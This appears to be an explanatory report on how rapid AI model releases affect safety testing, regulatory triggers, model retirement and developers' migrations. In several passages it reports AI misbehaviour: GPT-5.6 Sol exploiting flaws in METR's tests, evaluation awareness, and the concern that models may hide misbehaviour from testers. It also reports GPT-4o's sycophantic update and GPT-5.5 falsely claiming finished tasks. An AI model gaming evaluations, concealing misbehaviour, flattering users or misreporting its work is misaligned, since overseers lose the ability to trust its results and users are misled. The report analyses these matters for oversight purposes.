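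Even two products based on the same model can score differently on safety tests. OpenAI generally applies GPT-5.5's safety results to GPT-5.5 Pro, but it tests Pro separately where the extra computing power could matter. On one test of practical knowledge relevant to biological threats, Pro scored 81.67%, just above the expert level of 80%, which standard GPT-5.5 did not reach.

Monitoring after launch is the last defense. A lab can ban accounts, tighten a classifier or withdraw an update, as OpenAI did with one for GPT-4o. It can also pay outsiders to find weaknesses. OpenAI, for example, opened a bounty program for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.5's biological safeguards. Monitoring would be necessary even after months of testing, because millions of users will encounter situations no tester thought of.

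But monitoring can't undo harm that happens before the lab notices it. It is a reasonable way to find minor errors, but a poor substitute for pre-launch testing when a single successful attack could cause severe harm. When AISI tests a model only after release, as with Mythos 5.1, it can still report problems, but the lab can no longer fix them before anyone uses the model.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the limits of access

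Testers may fail to get a usable result even with good access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final and guardrail-free versions, the model's unedited reasoning, instructions for running the model in Codex, and OpenAI's updated answers about risk. METR then tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of software task it completes half the time. The model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

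| How METR scored the attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR's highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is at least 24 times its lowest, depending on how it treats disputed attempts. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the same choice had changed the estimate only from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. METR did not consider any of the GPT-5.6 Sol figures robust. Leaving out the disputed attempts did not help much, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

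Another week with the model would have solved this only if METR could also have repaired the tests and rerun them. Testers can fix some flaws before a lab has a new model ready, but they learn of others only when a more capable model finds them. AISI found similar behavior in all of its cyber capability evaluations in July 2026, so METR's tests were not unusual.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. The long-term trend and results that OpenAI shared from other benchmarks together suggested that the model was not far beyond existing ones in software and research. The judgment is plausible, but it relies partly on results the developer supplied and much less on METR's own measurement than its earlier evaluations did.

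METR was somewhat reassured that it and OpenAI had noticed the model's misbehavior, because the same monitoring might also catch something worse. It would worry more if a future model behaved much better in tests, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that traditional pre-release testing cannot distinguish a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehavior, because telling them apart would require deep access to the lab's internal systems.

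## Which changes trigger a new safety assessment

Labs now release models too often for outside testers to spend a month on each one, so labs and lawmakers need rules for which versions require a full assessment and which can rely on an earlier one. Most of the rules depend on whether a model has become materially more capable, which the developer usually judges, and none depends on the version number.

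### What the labs' own policies require

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these policies usually cover when to run evaluations, including during training, before deployment and after deployment. The labs differ in how they decide whether a changed model needs new tests.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. In each area, it defines a High level of capability and a more dangerous Critical level. OpenAI must assess any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a level whose risks an existing Safeguards Report doesn't address. (A Safeguards Report describes how a model could cause severe harm and how well the protections work.) The examples include:

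- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
- an agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only staff use it
- a major change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it
- an incremental update or distilled model with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

Most point versions that OpenAI doesn't consider frontier models would come under the last example. The word "unexpectedly" is odd, because a large planned improvement would be just as risky. The general rule would still cover a planned improvement that brought the model close to a new level. But once OpenAI has rated one model High and approved its safeguards, later versions can improve a great deal before they have a plausible chance of reaching Critical. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards.

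Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests before release. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior OpenAI staff, then decides whether the model has reached a new level or needs slower tests by human experts. The group also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that more frequent deployments were one reason to rely on automated tests, with deeper checks from time to time.

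The framework also ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for models that OpenAI distills, fine-tunes or compresses from one below the High level. This exemption is becoming less useful as small models improve. OpenAI rated all three sizes of GPT-5.6 High for both biology and cybersecurity, and Mowshowitz notes that no smaller model in an OpenAI family had received that rating before.

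Anthropic used to require a comprehensive assessment under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) if a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last model to receive one, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute combines computing power with better training methods, so a method that gets the same result from half the computing power doubles effective compute.

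The time limit was originally three months. According to Anthropic's policy history (2026), the company once finished its evaluations three days late, and then extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer has the fourfold rule. The July version requires a separate public risk analysis when Anthropic releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analyzed in public. A model used only inside the company requires an analysis if it significantly increases the risks from misalignment or automated research, and Anthropic then has 30 days to publish.

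Google has also moved from numerical triggers to judgment. Under its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under the September 2025 version, it assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment and repeats the assessment for later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

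xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 relies mainly on limits for test scores. For example, a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests and be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. A fixed score limit is easier to check than a "material" change, but it is only useful if the lab runs the test again on each new version.

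### What the law treats as a new model

In the European Union, a point version often isn't legally a new model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model's lifecycle starts with its large pretraining run, and everything the same company later builds from that run counts as the same model. If GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 share a base model, for example, they are one model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

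A company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the result as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This rule rarely affects ordinary fine-tuning, which uses far less.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give regulators a Model Report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company applies the code. OpenAI updates the report if it has reason to believe that further post-training, a new use of the model, a serious incident or another development has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. When it releases an updated model, it may run lighter tests to find out whether a full assessment or a new report is necessary.

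OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similar in safety to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if a more capable model is due in less than a month. The last exception could apply often, since OpenAI was within 30 days of its next numbered flagship about 45% of the time between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The new model would need its own assessment, but customers might keep using the old one under an outdated report.

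California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a series of updates can push a model over the threshold. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. A system card that contains the required information counts as a transparency report.

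The law leaves "substantially modified" undefined and requires each large developer to explain in its published framework how it decides that a modification is substantial enough to require disclosure. This avoids a fixed numerical threshold that might soon be out of date, but two labs could make the same change and only one would have to report it.

If Epoch AI's estimates are right, California's compute limit covers GPT-4.5 but not the newer and more capable GPT-5, while both models are well over the EU's lower limit. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't use compute limits, so it can cover a dangerous model that took relatively little compute to train.

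California and the lab frameworks also set different standards for harm. OpenAI's legal framework covers foreseeable risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A modification could therefore matter legally without coming close to the company's own thresholds.

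New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law, including its approach to new and substantially modified models. However, developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most critical incidents in California.

### GPT-4.1 and the missing system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card on April 14, 2025, the day before it updated its Preparedness Framework. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company wouldn't publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier model release, so what the public learned about a model depended on whether OpenAI classified it as frontier.

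Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TechCrunch that system cards were the industry's main tool for describing its safety tests. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project argued that GPT-4.1's gains made a safety report more important. GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, compared with 33.2% for GPT-4o.

OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke replied in May, when GPT-4.1 became available in ChatGPT. He said the model introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was not more intelligent than o3, which had a system card. OpenAI also launched a website with safety test results for its models, including GPT-4.1.

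The reply is fairly convincing on dangerous capabilities. GPT-4.1 scored four points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) than o3-mini, which OpenAI had released in January. If o3-mini didn't need extra safeguards, GPT-4.1 probably didn't either.

It is less convincing on behavior. After the release, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans reported that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers more often than GPT-4o when both had been fine-tuned on insecure code. A lab can't rule out that kind of change by showing that another of its models is more capable. The website addressed part of the criticism, but a month late, after developers had started using the model.

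The word "frontier" also creates a moving standard. When a lab's best model improves every two months, a model that would have needed a system card in January may not need one if released in April. Faster progress can therefore reduce the number of releases that get a full public report.

The newer laws might not have changed the outcome. California would have required a report only if training GPT-4.1 took more than 10^26 operations, and OpenAI has not published how many it used. In the EU, GPT-4.1 would have counted as part of an earlier model if both came from the same pretraining run. OpenAI would still have had to consider whether GPT-4.1's better coding ability required a new Model Report.

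### How small changes add up

Rules that require a new assessment after a significant change can fail if each version is only a little better than the last. Suppose a lab must reassess a model when effective compute has grown fourfold, and each new version has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. The third new version has 3.4 times the effective compute of the original, and the fourth has 5.1 times. If the lab compares each version only with the one before, it never has to do another assessment. If it compares each version with the last model it assessed, the fourth triggers one.

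The number of versions that can pass before a new assessment depends on the size of each step:

versions until reassessment = log(trigger) ÷ log(increase per version), rounded up

If a fourfold increase triggers an assessment, a lab whose versions each bring a 1.5-fold increase reaches the trigger at the fourth version, and one whose versions each bring a 1.2-fold increase reaches it at the eighth. With a release every 60 days, that takes 240 days and 480 days respectively. A time limit such as Anthropic's old six-month rule would require an assessment sooner in both cases.

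OpenAI's releases show how small gains can add up without triggering a new assessment. In Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, GPT-5.6 Sol is 11 points above GPT-5 on the ECI, but none of the main GPT-5 versions gained 5 points over the one before it. A rule that required an assessment after a 5-point gain over the previous version would therefore not have been triggered by any of them. If the rule instead measured gains from the last model assessed, GPT-5.4 would have triggered an assessment, at 6.5 points above GPT-5. GPT-5.6 Sol, at 4.6 points above GPT-5.4, would have fallen just short of triggering another.

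The existing rules don't all use the same baseline.

| Rule | Baseline for comparison | Can small steps add up to a trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Fixed capability levels and existing Safeguards Reports | Yes, as the model nears the next level |
| Anthropic's 2025 policy | Last model with a comprehensive assessment | Yes |
| Anthropic's July 2026 policy | All models whose relevant risks it has analyzed in public | Only if the models in between had no such analysis |
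| Google's September 2025 framework | Earlier versions of the model | Depends on which version Google uses |
| EU Code of Practice | The case for acceptable risk in the Model Report | Yes, until the company updates the report |
| California's SB 53 | An existing frontier model | Depends on the developer's own criteria |

A potential weakness of Anthropic's current rule is that even a brief risk analysis in a system card raises the baseline against which the next model is compared. If every system card includes one, a long series of small improvements may never trigger a separate report. This does little harm if the system cards are thorough, but the rule treats brief and thorough analyses the same.

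For a while, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.5 as a fixed baseline. When it launched that model, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable, because it was finding it harder to rule out a dangerous level of research ability and didn't want to rely on subjective judgments alone. It published the first of these reports, for Opus 4.6, on February 10, 2026, five days after the model's release. A fixed baseline prevents drift, but eventually every new model exceeds it, and the rule then requires a report for each release.

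All these capability measures can miss changes in behavior. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 wouldn't have triggered a new safety assessment by scoring higher on any of them, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't track sycophancy.

### Assessing a lab on a schedule

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy around Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months rather than with each new model. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. It must also include any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must also assess its security and safeguards, explain why it considers the remaining risk justified, and report where its practice has differed from what it said in the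 previous report.

Risk Reports have several advantages over assessing models one by one. Anthropic made 12 main releases between January 1 and December 5, 2026, but Risk Reports require only two to four large assessments a year. Staff have more time for each, and they can study risks from the company's overall use of AI, such as several models working together to train the next one. A release-based assessment would also miss a powerful model that a lab uses internally and never sells.

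METR has taken a similar approach to outside assessment. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 came from an exercise covering February and March, and it carried out a second from August to October. It now recommends studying developers' internal incidents, their control over AI agents, and how much automation is speeding up their research, which can all be assessed regardless of launch dates.

The main disadvantage is the time between reports. Anthropic has recently averaged one main release every 29 days, so about six models can come out in six months. The information in a Risk Report can also be up to 30 days old at publication, so a model released just after the cutoff might not be covered for seven months. METR's two exercises left a gap from April through July 2026, when the four main labs made 11 main releases.

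Anthropic's additional reports on individual models are meant to cover such gaps, but for public releases they are required only when capability increases significantly. A model that was much more deceptive but no more capable wouldn't meet that condition. Anthropic would probably describe the deception in the system card, but the Risk Report policy wouldn't require a separate analysis.

Outside review is also limited. Anthropic must get a review if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, requests one, though that review may be private. Otherwise, the policy requires one only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls a very high bar. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress and further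 acceleration is likely. In August, Anthropic privately estimated its pace at just below that doubling, so a slightly higher estimate could mean that a significantly redacted report needed a review even without a request from the trust. METR assessed the company that fall anyway.

When a review does take place, the policy gives reviewers 30 days to comment. Another Claude model could easily come out in that time.

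OpenAI's framework has a comparable trigger with a higher threshold. A model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it produces a generational advance, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. Under both policies, faster progress can itself be a reason for stronger oversight.

Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, about one every 34 days, and the May version changed the conditions for reports on individual models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle and criticizes Anthropic for breaking earlier promises that people had relied on. A lab with this flexibility can quickly correct a bad trigger, but can also loosen one that has become inconvenient.

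OpenAI has begun to bring assessors inside the company. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, lists the first four groups as METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. They work on site in a secure environment and evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring. If such groups have access throughout the year, they could notice an important change between scheduled reports.

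Developers must make some safety decisions before they publish a report or release a model. After OpenAI determined on August 7 that the unreleased Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, it required monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools, including outside training and testing. OpenAI said its safeguards needed to extend beyond the Preparedness Framework, which it promised to revise.

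### The government review of GPT-5.6

According to Mowshowitz, only users whom the White House had specifically approved could access GPT-5.6 during its preview, from June 26 to July 9, 2026. Controlling access in this way is different from grading the model against a fixed standard.

The government seems to have been worried mainly about cyberattacks. Officials were already concerned that people could get Anthropic's Fable to do security work by asking it to fix code, and Mowshowitz suspected that they were extending this concern to GPT-5.6 Sol. He thought the concern was mistaken, because finding a weakness is only one of many steps in a damaging attack. OpenAI rated Sol below Critical after the model failed to produce working exploits of the highest severity against widely used, well-protected software.

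The details of the review are uncertain. *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway* (Callahan, 2026) reports that the government cleared the model for public rollout on June 26 under a voluntary framework for pre-release testing. That date is hard to reconcile with the 13 days of restricted access that followed, unless officials had approved a gradual rollout. The article is also weak evidence because its listed author appears to be an AI writer.

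No federal law required OpenAI to get permission before releasing the model. California's SB 53 didn't let the state block the release either, because it requires only disclosure. The review seems to have depended on OpenAI's agreement, though refusing might not have been easy because the government is a major customer and can restrict technology exports.

The EU has more formal power. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, but companies don't need its approval before each release.

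A government check would be more useful if the tests behind it were reliable. Callahan reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned it might be in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for an earlier checkpoint of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the model might be less aware of being tested, or might just show it less often. Officials apparently published no criteria for the review, so other labs can't tell in advance whether their next point version will face the same restrictions.

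## What frequent releases do to users and developers

People who use AI models often get a new version without choosing it. A company can change the default model in its app, redirect an alias to a newer snapshot, or retire the model a customer was using. The new model is usually cheaper or more capable, but customers have to check whether it still does their particular work.

### How a new version reaches people

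A company can change which AI models most of its staff use by changing the default. In late June 2026, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said the company had cut its AI spending nearly in half while its staff's use of AI kept growing. According to CXM (2026), Coinbase made cheaper open-weight models such as GLM 5.2 the default for routine tasks. Engineers could still choose any model, but the savings suggest that most employees kept the default.

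Each time OpenAI points its chat-latest alias to a new model, any application that uses the alias switches to that model without anyone editing its code.

Retiring a model affects chat users and developers differently. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that existing conversations continue on a newer model. Custom GPTs, which users set up for particular tasks, also move automatically. In the API, however, requests to a retired model fail. Make, whose customers build automated workflows, warned in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow still using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would stop working on that date.

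A developer who gets an error at least knows that something has changed, while a ChatGPT user whose conversation has moved to another model may notice only that the answers sound different.

### How long models stay available

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model from the API. The minimum is three months for specialized variants, such as coding models, and previews may get only two weeks. Google can also retire previews with two weeks' notice.

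In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. An earlier version of the policy promised at least six months' notice and guaranteed at launch that each model would stay available for at least a year. The shorter notice doesn't necessarily mean that models will be retired sooner, since Anthropic now lists some current models as available until at least September 2027.

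The table shows how long several models have been or will be available, from release to announced retirement. The periods for GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that offers models from several labs, and T-Systems, a German reseller, are maximums because they start from the lab's release date, and the service may have added the model later.

| Model | Where | From | Until | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
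| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI API | Apr 14, 2025 | Jan 14, 2027 | 640 |
| o3 | OpenAI API | Apr 16, 2025 | Dec 11, 2026 | 604 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI API | Aug 7, 2025 | Dec 11, 2026 | 491 |
| GPT-5 | ChatGPT | Aug 7, 2025 | Feb 13, 2026 | 190 |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI API | Nov 13, 2025 | Apr 1, 2027 | 504 |
| GPT-5.1 | ChatGPT | Nov 13, 2025 | Mar 11, 2026 | 118 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI API | Feb 24, 2026 | Apr 1, 2027 | 401 |
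| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic API | May 22, 2025 | Jun 15, 2026 | 389 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GitHub Copilot | Feb 5, 2026 | Sep 1, 2026 | 208 |
| Claude Opus 5 | T-Systems | Jul 24, 2026 | Nov 30, 2026 | 129 |

OpenAI keeps models much longer in the API than in ChatGPT. Developers will have had GPT-5.1 for more than four times as long as ChatGPT users did. The newer API models in the table have shorter lifespans than the older ones, but this may be misleading because OpenAI's schedule lists only models whose retirement it has announced, which leaves out any recent model that will last longer.

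Customers who buy through another company can get less time before a model is removed. GitHub (2026) announced on July 31 that Copilot would drop Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on September 1, giving users 32 days' notice. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* lists Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5 for removal on the same day in November, less than six months after Anthropic released any of them. The cloud company DigitalOcean normally gives 14 days' notice, according to its *Model Support Policy*.

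Long notice periods are less useful when labs release models quickly. OpenAI announced on June 11, 2026, that it would retire GPT-5 six months later, and it now recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement. But GPT-6.1 Sol came out on September 29, which left developers 73 days to test it. The recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini, GPT-6.1 Terra, came out only 46 days before the deadline. A developer who started testing in June would have tested an older model and then had to decide whether to test again.

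OpenAI also appears to have broken its own rule of giving six months' notice. On October 14, it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave the API on January 14, 2027, three months later. The policy allows faster retirements for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI's schedule doesn't list one. A developer complained on OpenAI's forum about the missing notice. In another thread, *Clarification needed*, a developer asked whether the alias gpt-5-mini would keep working after OpenAI shut down the dated snapshot behind it. OpenAI's schedule lists both as ending on the same day.

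Anthropic says it retires models to free up computing capacity for new ones. It acknowledges that customers who value a particular model have to switch to another, and that researchers can no longer compare the retired model with later versions. It has promised to preserve the weights of its old models and hopes to make them available again one day.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI finished rolling out a sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025. Within two days, it could see that the model was behaving badly and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

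OpenAI's review found that before the launch, automated evaluations had looked good and users who tried the update in an A/B test had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy and had no launch test that measured it. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the favorable results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

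The A/B test was a poor way to find this problem because people tend to like flattery. A user who hears that a bad business plan is brilliant may give the answer a thumbs-up and discover the mistake months later. Testing more people would have measured approval more precisely without revealing the harm.

After the incident, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B test results were good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users and new evaluations for sycophancy. The quick rollback limited the damage, but was possible only because OpenAI still had the earlier version ready to run.

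### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI drew the opposite complaint less than four months later, when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested because they preferred the older model's tone, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Nairametrics (2026) reports that Altman promised ample notice if OpenAI ever retired the model.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. The company said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in custom GPTs until April 3.

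OpenAI said that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could be about 100,000 people. The percentage probably understates how many people preferred GPT-4o, because users had to pay for access and select it themselves. Even so, it is hard to argue that a company should run an old model indefinitely for one user in a thousand.

Some of the remaining users had become emotionally close to GPT-4o. They complained that GPT-5.2 felt different, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards to detect possible health problems and discourage such relationships. If OpenAI was right about the risks, keeping GPT-4o available would have left those users with a model the company considered less safe for them. But the same risks were also a reason to give them more than two weeks to adjust.

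Developers kept access to GPT-4o longer than ChatGPT users did. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI planned to remove chatgpt-4o-latest, an alias for the chat version, from the API on February 16 after about three months' notice. The dated GPT-4o snapshots will remain until January 2027, 11 months after ChatGPT users lost the model.

### Why a better model can break an application

A new version can improve on average while failing at tasks the old one handled well:

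change in average score = share of tasks fixed − share of tasks broken

Suppose the old version of a model passes 85% of a company's test tasks and the new one passes 90%. The new version might have fixed 5% of the tasks and broken none, or fixed 9% and broken 4%. The average score is the same either way, but in the second case about one in 21 tasks that used to work now fails, and customers will complain.

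A new model can break a program just by changing the format of its answers. If the program expects a bare list of numbers, a friendly introductory sentence can make it crash, even though a person would find the answer clearer. A model that is better at planning may also search a database three times where the old version searched once, which can exceed a time limit.

Labs also change how developers have to call a model. gentic.news' *Claude 4.6 Migration Deadline* warned customers leaving Opus 4 that they needed to update their code for a new way of controlling the model's reasoning and a new output setting. Kew's *GPT-5.5 is in the API. Don't just bump the version string* pointed out that OpenAI's guide described GPT-5.5 as "a new model family to tune for, not a drop-in replacement". GPT-5.5 uses medium reasoning effort by default, so a developer who relied on a different default could get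 different results after changing only the model.

New versions can also refuse different requests. One subscriber quoted by Nairametrics complained that GPT-4o flagged harmless conversations about Airbnb while o3 and GPT-4.1 didn't. This is only one person's account, but a travel company would have good reason to check for such a difference before switching models.

Some regressions matter because nobody notices them at first. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.5 was more likely than GPT-5.4 to claim falsely that it had finished a task. A team that checked only whether GPT-5.5 wrote better code could have switched to it and then trusted more false reports.

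A lower price per token can still lead to a higher bill if the model uses more tokens. For example, a model that costs 20% less per token but uses 30% more tokens costs 4% more overall (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). Claude Opus 5.5 was a better deal than this because it cost less per token and, according to Anthropic, also needed fewer tokens to finish a task. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that the price of rereading stored text fell by 60%, so customers who repeatedly send the same long documents could save more than others.

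When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down, on the same day, any versions that companies have fine-tuned for their own use. Customers with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will lose it on January 14, 2027, eight days after OpenAI stops its remaining self-service customers from starting new fine-tuning jobs. They will have to write better instructions for a standard model or move to another provider.

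People sometimes suspect that a model has become worse when it hasn't changed. In *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, the developer NinjaHawk (2026) checked for changes in Claude Opus 5.5 by asking it the same 78 questions every day. NinjaHawk chose them from 2,336 candidates because the model got them right only some of the time, which makes a small change easier to detect. Opus 5.5 scored 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the last ten.

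The differences had a standard error of 1.8 points, so they are consistent with no change. The test could easily have missed a drop of 3 or 4 points, and it covered academic questions rather than long coding tasks. Still, for Opus 5.5, the results don't support the common complaint that labs quietly weaken a model soon after launch.

### How developers protect their applications

The simplest protection is pinning, which means using a fixed snapshot instead of an alias. Digital Matters' *How to Pin AI Model Versions So Your CMS Plugins Keep Working* (2026) explains it for website owners, whose plug-ins may depend on a model they have never thought about. Pinning lets a developer decide when the model changes, but only until the lab retires the snapshot. OpenAI includes the shutdown date in the model information that programs can request, so a developer can set up an automatic warning.

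The next step is to build a test set from the application's own work, including ordinary requests, past failures, and rare requests where a mistake would be serious. In NinjaHawk's experiment, about 97% of the candidate questions were answered either always correctly or always incorrectly, so they were little help in detecting small changes. A developer may learn more from a few dozen difficult cases, each run several times, than from hundreds of easy ones.

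The developer then runs the old and new models side by side. OpenAI recommends comparing their answers, speed and cost on representative requests. Suppose that out of 200 cases, the new model fixes 20 and breaks 12, a net gain of 8. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 6 (√32 ≈ 5.7), so this is weak evidence that the new one is better. The 12 broken cases are more informative. If they are all refunds for large orders, the developer shouldn't switch yet, even though the new model did better overall.

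Switching to a new model in stages can reveal problems the tests missed. A developer might send 5% of real requests to the new model, watch for errors and complaints, then raise the share over several days. If the developer handles 100,000 requests a day, the new model would get 5,000 on the first day. A rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% would then produce about 100 failures instead of 50, and the developer could switch back. Switching back is possible only while the old model is available, so it is risky to start a staged switch in the last week before the old model's retirement.

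Large customers often connect through a gateway, a service that passes requests to models from many labs. The cloud company Vercel's gateway added about 10 models a week in the 90 days before November 2026, according to AI Founders' *Vercel's Virtual Models Free You From the Lab* (2026). Vercel lets developers write a "virtual" model name in their code and decide separately which real model it refers to. This makes changing labs easier, but AI Founders warns that the virtual name belongs to Vercel, so the customer depends on the gateway instead. AI Founders advises developers to keep this layer easy to move and to pin the model that their own tests covered.

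### How quickly customers switch

Vercel's data show customers moving to new models quickly. Its *AI Gateway production index* covers seven months of traffic to April 2026 from more than 200,000 teams. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took most of the Sonnet family's traffic by its first full month, though older versions were still available. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 received 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8 within four days of Fable 5's launch.

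By November, Vercel's data put the half-life of a model at just six weeks, according to Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*. Most traffic ran on models less than two months old. If the half-life describes a steady decline from a model's peak, then:

share of peak use remaining = 0.5^(weeks since the peak ÷ 6)

A model's usage on the gateway falls to a quarter of its peak after twelve weeks and to about 5% after six months, so most customers there leave a model long before the lab retires it.

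The actual decline in a model's use probably slows after the first few months. In July 2026, 81% of the gateway's tokens went to models that had not been on it six months earlier, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The other 19% went to older models, much more than a steady six-week half-life would imply. Use of one older model, GPT-5 nano, was still growing, and it accounted for 85% of the increase in OpenAI's tokens that month because it was cheap. OpenAI will shut it down on December 11.

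Growth can also make switching look faster than it is. The gateway's token volume rose 59% in July. At that rate, a model whose traffic stayed the same would lose nearly half its share in six weeks. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on July 16, handled 82% of all Kimi tokens by the last week of the month. Use of the older Kimi models fell only slightly, so most of K3's traffic came from new work.

Following the same customers over time gives better evidence of switching. Of the thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models, and three in five changed at least a quarter. But these are unusually active customers who have chosen a service that lets them switch models by changing one line of code. Vercel, which sells that service, benefits when companies believe they need to switch often.

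Using data from OpenRouter, Tunguz (2026), a technology investor, reports that models keep between a high single-digit percentage and about 40% of their customers after five months. A six-week half-life would leave about 8%, near the bottom of that range. The groups that keep 40% have a half-life of roughly 16 weeks. Tunguz assumes that ordinary software companies keep about 90% of their customers after five months.

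In *The Cinderella "Glass Slipper" Effect*, Aubakirova (2025) contrasts AI models with ordinary software, where a company often launches a basic product and hopes customers stay while it improves. A model that already handles a customer's difficult task may keep that customer even when a rival overtakes it in a ranking, because switching would bring little benefit and some risk.

Customers don't always switch from a lab's older models to its newest one. Using payment data from the business-spending company Ramp, Tunguz found that a month after launch, Fable 5 accounted for 6% of Anthropic tokens and 11% of business spending on Anthropic models. Its share of spending was still about 11% a month later. These figures imply that businesses paid almost twice as much per token for Fable as for other Claude models, so price probably limited its adoption.

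Fable 5 did better on Vercel's gateway, where it received 13.2% of all spending in July, about a fifth of the 65.1% that went to Anthropic. Software developers are probably more willing than the average business to pay for the strongest model. The plateau also began soon after a three-week suspension and around the release of the cheaper Opus 5, either of which may have affected it.

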